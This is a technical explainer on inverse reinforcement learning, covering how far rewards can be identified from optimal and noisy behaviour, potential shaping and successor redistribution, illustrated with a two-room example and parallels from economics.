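# Identifying reward and cost functions from behaviour, and reusing them in new environments

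## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the objective of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, from its behaviour. The objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem starts from behaviour instead, because often nobody can write the reward function down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a labour economist who sees which job offers workers accept, a health economist who sees which treatments physicians choose, and an engineer with recordings of expert pilots. All three have records of decisions, but the records don't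 include the rewards.

Control engineers usually work with a cost function instead, which gives the agent's cost at each step. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the two formulations are equivalent. Many studies also narrow the search by fixing a list of features in advance, such as effort and speed, and assuming that the cost is a weighted sum of them. The unknowns are then the cost weights, one for each feature.

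### The decision problem

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do there. The transition law T(s′|s,a), or dynamics, gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. The reward function r(s,a) gives the agent's gain on that step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. The environment consists of the states, actions, transition law and discount factor, but not the reward.

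A policy π(a|s) gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the best policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over the available actions

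Take an agent that lives in two rooms, A and B. In each room it can "stay" or "switch" to the other room, and both actions always succeed. Each step that begins in B gives a reward of 1, whichever action the agent takes, and each step that begins in A gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to go to B and stay there. Staying in B forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9), so V(B) = 10. Switching from A gives no reward on that step and puts the agent in B on the next, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other action is worse in each room. Leaving B gives Q(B, switch) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10, and staying in A for a step gives Q(A, stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 9.

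### Choices with noise in them

If demonstrators optimised perfectly, a single action would be certain in nearly every state. Real demonstrators are rarely so consistent. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different people in the same observed state typically make different choices. A model that assumes perfect optimisation gives any departure from the best action zero probability, so it cannot explain even one.

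The common remedy is to assume a soft-optimal agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and about 0.69 when it tosses a fair coin between two. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the approach built on this assumption the most popular formulation of the field. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the policy that results:

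π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q and V now include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to receive, and V is a smoothed maximum of Q over actions, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), instead of the plain maximum. This definition of V makes the action probabilities add up to 1. An action becomes less likely the further its Q falls below V, but its probability never reaches zero.

The coefficient λ, the temperature, sets how much worse an action must be before the agent reliably avoids it. In the two rooms, the action that leads to B has a Q-value 0.9 higher than the action that leads to A, from either room and at any temperature. This is because the rooms offer the same destinations and B's reward is 1 higher, so their values differ by exactly 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The agent heads for B on more than 99.9 per cent of steps with λ = 0.1, about 71 per cent with λ = 1, and about 52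 per cent with λ = 10. As λ falls to zero, the agent becomes the perfect optimiser of the previous section. At λ = 1 the values are higher than that optimiser's, at roughly 13.4 in B and 12.4 in A, because they include the entropy bonus.

### The inverse problem and its origins

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's behaviour in a Markov decision process whose reward is not given. The behaviour is provided as either the expert's policy or a set of trajectories, which are sequences of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there.

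Cao and colleagues separate two difficulties in that definition. The first is the statistical problem of estimating the policy from a finite record, which the observer does by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent is soft-optimal and can get from any state to any other, it tries every action in every state repeatedly, and the frequencies converge to the true probabilities. The same counting recovers the transition law. The second difficulty is working out which reward produced the policy, and it remains even when the observer knows the exact policy, the transition law, the discount factor and the temperature. Someone who watches the two-room agent for long enough can estimate the figure of 71 per cent as precisely as they like, but they still can't tell that B gives a reward of 1 and A gives 0, because many other rewards lead to the same percentages.

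Three disciplines arrived at this problem separately. In control theory, Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing an optimal controller. The work that followed is called inverse optimal control, and researchers later applied it to human movement. Economists came to the problem through structural estimation, which tries to infer the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices instead of just summarising the choices. Sargent studied the demand for labour this way in 1978, and in 1987 Rust extended McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to choices made over time. In machine learning, Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use these to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out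 what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

The economists' model and the machine-learning model explain an agent's choices differently but can predict the same distribution of trajectories. In the economic version, the agent optimises perfectly, but its reward contains a random component that it can see and the observer cannot. Kang proves that if these hidden components follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the agent's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. No amount of recorded behaviour can then distinguish the two models. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy, and prefer the hidden component as an explanation. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a third model, in which the agent calculates its values as a perfect optimiser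 would and then chooses among the actions with some error. This model is not equivalent to the other two, because the agent ignores its own future errors when it calculates the value of an action.

### Why not just copy the policy

Reproducing an expert's behaviour does not seem to require recovering a reward. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function from states to actions, without assuming that the expert is optimising anything.

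The standard reply is that the reward carries over to new circumstances and the policy does not. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose someone rewires the two rooms so that "stay" now moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. An agent that copies the old policy still presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B. If it starts in A, it stays there and earns nothing. If it starts in B, it earns 1, then moves to A and stays there. An agent that knows the reward can work out its best actions again and earn the same 9 and 10 as before. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even a slight change in the transition noise can make a learned policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to repair the policy directly. On this argument, the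 reward needs at most to be extended to cover any new states. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents inverse reinforcement learning as the more generalisable of the two methods.

I would add two qualifications here only if they were small, but they are not.

The argument holds for the true reward, but an observer has only an estimate, and an estimate that fits the old behaviour can still mislead in a new environment. The reward is also not always simpler to learn than the policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) advises asking which of the two describes the desired behaviour more compactly. It notes that recovering the reward is often hard in robotic manipulation, because it is difficult to extract the features of a scene that matter to the task.

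The Lucas critique is economists' version of the argument for recovering the reward. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) criticised the large forecasting models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in those models summarise people's decision rules for spending, investing and setting prices. These rules are optimal for the circumstances people expect, so they change when a new government policy changes those circumstances. A model could therefore forecast the near future very well and still be worthless as a guide to what a new policy would do.

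Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained the idea with American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance far enough to keep the ball, and on the fourth it often punts, or kicks the ball away. Sargent describes a team that punts on 93 to 100 per cent of fourth downs in its own territory, week after week. Anyone could predict that it will punt again next Sunday, against any opponent, without understanding the game. But if the league allowed six downs, anyone who knew football would stop expecting a punt on the fourth. Sargent compares this to the failure of economic models from the late 1960s to predict how the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s would affect output, employment and prices.

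### Three aims

How much of the reward an observer needs to recover depends on what they want it for. The least demanding aim is to imitate the agent in the environment where it was observed. The policy is enough for that, and a learner that does infer a reward can use any reward that leads to the right policy. A perfect optimiser goes to B whether the rewards in B and A are 5 and 3 or 1 and 0. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known project that used a reward in this way, as a means of making a helicopter fly well. Researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

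Predicting the agent's behaviour in a new environment, or acting on its behalf there, requires the learned reward to rank the options correctly under a transition law that the demonstrations never covered. A reward for pressing "switch" in A and "stay" in B reproduces the original two-room behaviour perfectly but favours the wrong actions after the rewiring. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that any reward that matches the policy is enough for imitation, but that valid predictions in a changed environment may need the specific reward that the agent faces.

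Denmark's car tax shows why economists accept the extra burden. The tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so past data held almost no direct evidence about what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust report that in 2022 Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the market would look like under other rates. Engineers use learned rewards to choose actions as well as to predict behaviour. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team working on Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

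The third aim is to learn what the agent wants, and the reward itself is the end product. Ramachandran and Amir give preference elicitation as the standard case. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 conference paper, describes a robot that shares a person's reward function but does not initially know what that function is, so it has to find out as part of its job.

This aim can require information that the other two do not need. If every reward in the two rooms were multiplied by 100, a perfect optimiser would make the same choices under the old wiring or any other, so getting the scale wrong does not harm imitation or prediction. The scale matters when weighing this agent's interest in room B against another agent's interest in keeping it out. The Danish study concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most citizens better off.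 An economist can count the winners from each household's own ranking of life before and after the change, but also needs a common unit to add up their gains and compare them with everyone else's losses.

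## What perfectly optimal behaviour reveals

A demonstrator that always takes a best action reveals less about the reward than a noisy one would. Even an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy, the transition law and the discount factor learns little about the reward.

### The Ng and Russell inequalities

Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which rewards are compatible with such a policy. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of state rewards, P* for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the matrix that results from taking action a in every state. An agent that follows the policy gets the reward of its current state plus the discounted value of the next one, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives

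V = (I − γP*)^(-1) R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure from it pays. Taking action a once and then returning to the policy must never beat following the policy throughout. Both courses collect the same reward in the current state, so that term cancels, and what remains is a comparison of the places they lead to: P*V must be at least P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition:

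(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

Oh goes through the proof line by line in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observed action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would, with values calculated for an agent that follows the observed policy. This gives one inequality for each state and alternative action. Each inequality restricts the reward R to one side of a boundary but does not determine any of its values. Cao and colleagues trace this pessimism about identifying R back to Kalman, who observed that we can infer only that an optimal controller's actions maximise the Q-function, not that they are the only actions that do.

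In the two rooms, the observed policy is to switch in A and stay in B. Its values are V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). In either room, the alternative action leads to A instead of B, so both inequalities reduce to V(B) ≥ V(A). The difference V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A), which leaves a single condition:

R(B) ≥ R(A)

Watching the agent for longer reveals nothing more. With rewards written in the order (A, B), the true reward (0, 1) satisfies the condition, and so do (−5, −4) and (0, 1,000,000). Agents with these three rewards behave identically, even though the second loses 4 on every step in B, which is still better than losing 5 in A, and the third gains 1,000,000 on every step in B.

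### Constants, units and missing comparisons

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves the inequalities unchanged, because each row of P* and P_a sums to 1 and the constant drops out of the difference. Multiplying every reward by a positive number keeps every true inequality true. Amin and Singh prove that both changes preserve the optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, transition law and discount factor. They therefore treat these changes as a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. All three of the two-room rewards above then become (0, 1).

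Constant rewards are a separate problem. If A and B give the same reward, the agent's actions don't affect how much reward it gets, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The left side of the Ng and Russell condition is then zero, which satisfies the condition. Amin and Singh point out that observing the agent in more environments never rules this explanation out. No algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent either, because such an agent might behave exactly like one that prefers B, and the algorithm would then get one of the two wrong.

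Once the observer has fixed the units and set aside the constant reward, only (0, 1) remains. This is true only with two rooms. If there is a third room, C, and the agent can go from any room to any room but always goes to B, the inequalities are R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C), and neither compares A with C. In the order (A, B, C), the rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0) both fit, and no change of units turns one into the other. If someone locked room B, an agent with the first reward would go to C and an agent with the second would go to A. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a different experiment could distinguish the two rewards.

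### Every compatible reward

Attaching rewards to states alone makes the problem look easier than it is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the compatible rewards exactly when the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They assume that the demonstrator uses all of its optimal actions, so that where two actions tie for best it sometimes takes each. They prove that such a policy fixes the reward up to what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. A reward R′ is an optimality-preserving transformation of the true reward if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that

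E[R′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

with equality exactly when a is optimal under the true reward. E stands for the average over next states.

Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward R′. In each state, equality holds for at least one action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left side over the available actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R′, and the optimal value function is its only solution.

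The observer can also use the definition to construct compatible rewards. The observer chooses any number Ψ(s) for each state, then gives each optimal action an expected reward of Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] and every other action an expected reward below its own value of that expression. This procedure always produces a compatible reward, and it can produce every compatible reward.

If Ψ(A) = 100 and Ψ(B) = 0 in the two rooms, switching out of A must earn 100 − 0.9 × 0 = 100, and staying in B must earn 0. Staying in A must earn less than 100 − 90 = 10, say 9, and switching from B back to A must earn less than 0 − 90 = −90, say −91. An agent with these rewards leaves A at once and never goes back, as the true agent does. Yet A is now the more valuable room, worth 100 to an agent in it, while B is worth 0.

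*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) splits a compatible reward for states and actions into a part built from a freely chosen value function and a penalty on each action that the demonstrator avoids. The two rooms have four unknown rewards, one for each action in each room. A compatible reward also has four adjustable numbers, two values and two penalties, and the only restriction is that the penalties cannot be negative. The demonstrations therefore exclude many rewards but don't determine any single quantity. The exception is when a demonstrator is known to use all its optimal actions and takes two of them in the same state, since the Q-values of those two must then be equal.

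Giving the demonstrated action a positive reward and every other action 0 will, in general, explain the behaviour only if the positive reward is the same in every state. Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive reward will work, but if the reward is 100 for switching in A and 1 for staying in B, the agent does better to move back and forth between the rooms, collecting 100 on every second step, than to stay in B.

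The observer also assumes that the demonstrator uses all its optimal actions. An action that never occurs must then be strictly worse, which rules out the constant reward. Without this assumption, as Skalse and colleagues note, the compatible rewards no longer fall into separate groups. For example, the zero reward can explain both an agent that heads for B and one that heads for A, although the rewards (0, 1) and (1, 0) cannot explain each other's behaviour. Real demonstrators often settle on one of two equally good actions out of habit, so the assumption will sometimes be false. This does little harm if the observer only wants a good policy in the same environment, because the learned reward may undervalue an equally good action but will not make a bad one look optimal.

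### States the demonstrator never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. But recordings show only the states the demonstrator reached, and a perfect optimiser may avoid much of its environment. If the two-room agent starts in B, it stays there, and the observer never sees what it would do in A.

Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in the unvisited states is then essentially unconstrained, except that the rewards for entering those states may have to offset high rewards inside them. Suppose that staying in B earns 1 per step, so that V(B) = 10, and staying in A earns 1,000 per step, so that V(A) = 10,000. Staying in B is still optimal if switching out of it carries a penalty of more than 8,990. The recording is consistent with these rewards, although an observer may find them absurd. If rewards depend only on the room, there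 can be no such penalty, and the agent's staying in B implies R(B) ≥ R(A).

Earlier definitions of the compatible set did not allow for this gap. As *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes, they assume that the demonstrator's policy is available in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that if a learner accepts only rewards certain to meet such a definition, those rewards must make all actions equally good wherever the learner has not seen the demonstrator act. For the agent that never leaves B, with rewards attached to rooms, only constant rewards qualify, so the learner discards the one thing the recording established.

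### Rules for picking one reward

Most algorithms return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing one from the compatible set, although an observer can also plan with the whole set. The three-room agent is a good test of such rules because its behaviour contains no information about how A compares with C.

Using what they called a heuristic, Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Their linear program maximises the difference in Q-value between the demonstrated action and the next best action, summed over all states. Doubling every reward doubles this sum, so the program has no solution unless the size of the rewards is limited. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list that limit as a fix, along with an optional penalty on the total size of the rewards for users who want rewards of zero in most states.

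If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum-margin choice of rewards for rooms A, B and C is (0, 1, 0). This implies that the agent is indifferent between A and C, which no observation supports. The two rooms get equal rewards because raising either one would shrink the margin.

A preference for small or simple rewards does worse on its own, because it selects the reward that is zero everywhere, which is compatible with any behaviour. When this preference is added to the margin as a penalty, the answer jumps suddenly at a certain penalty size. In this example, the three margins add up to 2.7 times R(B) when A and C are at 0, so a penalty of less than 2.7 per unit of reward leaves the answer at (0, 1, 0), and a larger one changes it to (0, 0, 0). The analyst's choice of penalty therefore determines whether the agent appears to want anything.

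Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver given only the constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or on how it breaks ties. They exclude the constant reward by maximising the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy they assume is much worse, but the answer then depends on the baseline. For example, suppose the three-room agent starts in A and rewards are again limited to between 0 and 1. If the baseline stays in A forever, this method sets A's reward to 0 and leaves C's undetermined. If the baseline moves to C and stays there, the same demonstrations lead the method to set C's reward to 0 and leave A's undetermined.

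Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour. If the agent is a perfect optimiser, every reward that makes the observed actions uniquely best gives them probability 1. Observing those actions therefore rules out the incompatible rewards and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 for each of the three rooms, the average of the remaining rewards is (0.375, 0.75, 0.375). The averages for A and C are equal only because the prior was the same for both. An observer who was already certain that C was better than A, or that A was better than C, would remain certain after seeing the behaviour.

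Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. The two rooms with state rewards are an extreme case, in which heading for A and heading for B each have a prior probability of one half, while the other two deterministic policies, always staying and always switching, have a probability of zero. I hesitate to call this a defect, since an agent that cares only about which room it is in has no reason to alternate between them. But the observer still has to choose between a uniform prior over rewards and one over policies, and can't use the demonstrations to decide.

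Lazzati and Metelli build a prior that gives every deterministic policy the same weight, then average the rewards that remain compatible with the demonstrations. After rescaling, the average is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. In states the demonstrator never visited, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

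In the two rooms, this rewards the agent for pressing "switch" in A and "stay" in B, which is the same reward that favoured the wrong actions after the rooms were rewired. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a ten-by-ten grid, where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment. When the agent planned with the averaged reward, it mostly repeated the actions it had seen, even though they now moved it the other way.

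## What noisily optimal behaviour reveals

If a soft-optimal agent rarely makes a particular mistake, that mistake must be much worse than the best action, so an observer can learn about each action's value from how often the agent takes it. For example, if the agent leaves B on 29 per cent of steps, the observer can work out how much better it is to stay.

The calculation runs the soft-optimal policy backwards. Taking the logarithm of π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) gives

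λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Since V(s) is the same for every action in a state, it drops out of a comparison between two actions a and b:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s))

Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, and Kang uses it as the starting point for recovering rewards from choices.

In the two rooms with λ = 1, the agent heads for B, or stays there, with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 0.71. The odds are 2.46 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.46 is 0.9, so the action that leads to B has a Q-value 0.9 higher than the other. If the reward depends on the room alone, both actions collect the same reward on the current step and differ only in where they lead. The 0.9 is then the discounted gap between the values of the rooms, and V(B) − V(A) = 0.9/0.9 = 1. Because the rooms offer the same destinations, this is also the gap between their rewards:

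R(B) − R(A) = 1

The perfect optimiser's behaviour gave only R(B) ≥ R(A).

The difference is in units of λ. An agent with rewards of 0 and 10 and a temperature of 10 would behave identically, so an observer who doesn't know λ can recover the rewards only as multiples of it. Once λ is fixed, however, changing the scale of the rewards changes the behaviour. Doubling them would raise the probability of heading for B from 71 to 86 per cent.

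Too little or too much noise makes it hard for the observer to estimate rewards from a limited record. At λ = 0.1 the agent takes the worse action about once in 8,100 steps, so a record of 1,000 steps will probably contain no mistakes, in which case the observer cannot compute the odds. At λ = 10 mistakes are common, but the agent chooses each action about half the time. The standard error of the estimated 0.9 after 1,000 steps is then about 0.63, compared with 0.07 at λ = 1. A long enough record solves both problems.

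Noise also reveals behaviour in states that a perfect optimiser never visits. A noisy agent that starts in B moves to A after about three and a half steps on average, and we can then observe what it does there. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent's trajectories determine its policy in every state it can reach, so only the rewards in unreachable states remain entirely unconstrained.

### One reward for every value function

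The exact answer above depends on the reward being the same for both actions in a room. If the rewards can differ, the observer knows the gap between two Q-values but not how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from the value of the next state.

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Suppose the observer knows the transition law, the discount factor, the temperature and a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem is that exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

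f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over the next states s′ that action a can lead to.

No other reward has both the value function v and the soft-optimal policy π. If a reward f has both, then Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] by definition, and Q(s,a) − v(s) = λ log π(a|s) because π is soft-optimal. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the formula, f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

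The rest of the proof checks that this reward really does produce v and π. Its value function V must satisfy the soft-optimal equation

V(s) = λ log Σ exp((f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)])/λ), summed over actions a

If V = v, the two terms in γE[v(s′)] cancel, which leaves λ log π(a|s) + v(s) inside the brackets. The right side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v is a solution.

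It is also the only solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. Their averages over next states differ by at most D, and discounting reduces this to γD. The smoothed maximum on the right side cannot change by more than the largest change in the numbers that go into it, as Kang shows, so the two solutions differ by at most γD in every state. D is therefore no larger than γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero. (Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route, examining the states where the gap between V and v is largest and smallest.)

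Since v is the value function, the soft-optimal policy for f is exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ). Because Q(s,a) − v(s) equals λ log π(a|s), this policy is π.

The observer can therefore choose any value function and find a reward to match. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). In the two rooms, this reward is about −0.34 for heading to B and −1.24 for heading to A, from either room. An agent with this reward is myopic. It gains nothing from being in one room rather than the other, and presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B because it prefers pressing those buttons. Its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the agent that wants to be in B. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

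The theorem holds for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, so a single policy contains no evidence about how much the agent cares about the future. It also applies to every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, so if the reward can be any function of state and action, no such policy can be evidence against the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal.

### Counting the unknowns

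The policy leaves one free number for each state, the value v(s). With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total, which is |S| fewer than the number of unknown rewards.

The two rooms have four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two numbers free. A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each has 400 unknown rewards, and the policy leaves 100 numbers free. In general, the free share is 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so it shrinks as actions are added, but watching the agent for longer does not reduce it.

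A perfect optimiser's behaviour determines neither the value function nor the penalty on each avoided action. For a soft-optimal agent, λ log π(a|s) replaces the penalty. The observer can measure this term, but the value function remains undetermined.

### Potential shaping

This freedom was familiar in another context before anyone applied it to inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn a task, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. A careless bonus can backfire, because the agent may do better by collecting the bonus than by completing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lacked a particular form. The safe form is potential shaping. The engineer picks any function Φ of states, called the potential, and changes the reward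 to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, discounting makes each gain equal to the loss on the next step, so these terms cancel and only −Φ of the starting state remains. The return of every trajectory from a given start therefore changes by the same amount. The argument also covers soft-optimal agents, because their entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward.

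Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 in the two rooms, with λ = 1:

| Room and action | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward | True Q | Shaped Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.17 | 11.17 | 0.29 |
| A, switch | 0 | +9 | 9 | 12.07 | 12.07 | 0.71 |
| B, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 | 13.07 | 3.07 | 0.71 |
| B, switch | 1 | −10 | −9 | 12.17 | 2.17 | 0.29 |

Shaping lowers both Q-values in B by 10 and leaves those in A unchanged. The gap between the two actions is still 0.9 in each room, so the action probabilities do not change. But the two rewards suggest very different motives if they are read as descriptions of what the agent wants. The true agent is rewarded for every step it spends in B, while the shaped agent gets a single large reward for moving from A to B, nothing for staying there, and a penalty for leaving.

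Potential shaping accounts for all of the freedom in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. Suppose that two rewards f₁ and f₂ produce the same policy and have value functions v₁ and v₂. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the term λ log π(a|s), and setting Φ = v₁ − v₂ gives

f₂(s,a) − f₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Choosing a different value function is the same as choosing a potential. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where the potential is the same in every state. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 adds 1 to every reward. Kang credits an earlier version of the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities can differ only by a potential of this kind.

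*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also contains a converse, which shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make the agent's policy suboptimal. This result concerns changes that are safe in every environment. In one known environment, a perfect optimiser's behaviour is compatible with many other changes, including larger penalties on the actions it already avoids. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour rules those out, because a larger penalty would make the avoided action rarer.

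Shaping leaves some comparisons between rewards unchanged, and the observer can know these exactly. Any potential Φ adds the same amount to the returns of two paths with the same start, end and number of steps, so the difference between their returns does not depend on Φ. Starting from A, the agent can wait there for two steps, or switch to B and come straight back. Waiting earns 0 under both rewards in the table. The round trip earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the shaped one. The observer can therefore learn from the policy that a visit to B is worth 0.9 more than waiting, but not whether the agent gains from arriving, from being there or from leaving.

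### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on where the action leads, there is a second way to change it without changing the policy. Suppose the door between the rooms sometimes sticks, so that "switch" in A works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. If we add 1 to the reward whenever the door opens and subtract 4 whenever it sticks, the average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The agent must choose before it finds out whether the door will open, and its choice depends only on the average reward, so its policy stays the same.

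This is successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It covers any change to R(s,a,s′) that preserves E[R(s,a,s′)], the average over next states, for every state and action. This includes any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. In the original two rooms, where both actions always succeed, these are the only changes it allows. For example, the reward for pressing "stay" in A and ending up in B could be a million without affecting behaviour.

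Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal (in their terms, maximum-causal-entropy) policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. They first show that two sets of Q-values give the same action probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant within each state. They then show that the Q-values determine the average reward of each state and action, and vice versa. So if the Q-values for two rewards differ by B(s) in each state, the average rewards differ by B(s) − γE[B(s′)], which is shaping with Φ = −B. Any remaining difference between the rewards does not change these averages, so it is successor redistribution.

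They prove the same for Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann-rational agent, which ignores its own future errors. The action it takes most often in each state is the one a perfect optimiser would take, and the relative frequency of any other action shows how much worse that action is. The rest of the argument is the same.

The two models allow the same changes, but they do not always lead to the same rewards. They happen to do so with the probabilities in the table. If the agent still headed for B from A on 71 per cent of steps but stayed in B on 90 per cent, no reward for states and actions would be compatible with both models. The observer therefore has to decide which model describes the agent before drawing any conclusion about the reward.

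Researchers disagree about how much successor redistribution matters. Cao and colleagues say that letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing in a fixed environment, since R(s,a,s′) can always be replaced with its average over next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that this dependence reveals structure that the earlier analysis misses. I think both are right about the case they have in mind. Only the average matters while the probabilities of the next states stay fixed, but if those probabilities change, the same R(s,a,s′) can have a different average.

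The remaining ambiguity comes from observing policies, not from noise. Suppose a person chose between staying in B for one step, worth 1, and taking no step, worth 0, with the same exponential noise and λ = 1. The person would pick the step 73 per cent of the time, and the logarithm of the odds would equal the reward, with no future value mixed in. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps and empty ones, determine the reward of every possible transition. Without noise, the same comparisons would only rank the stretches. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

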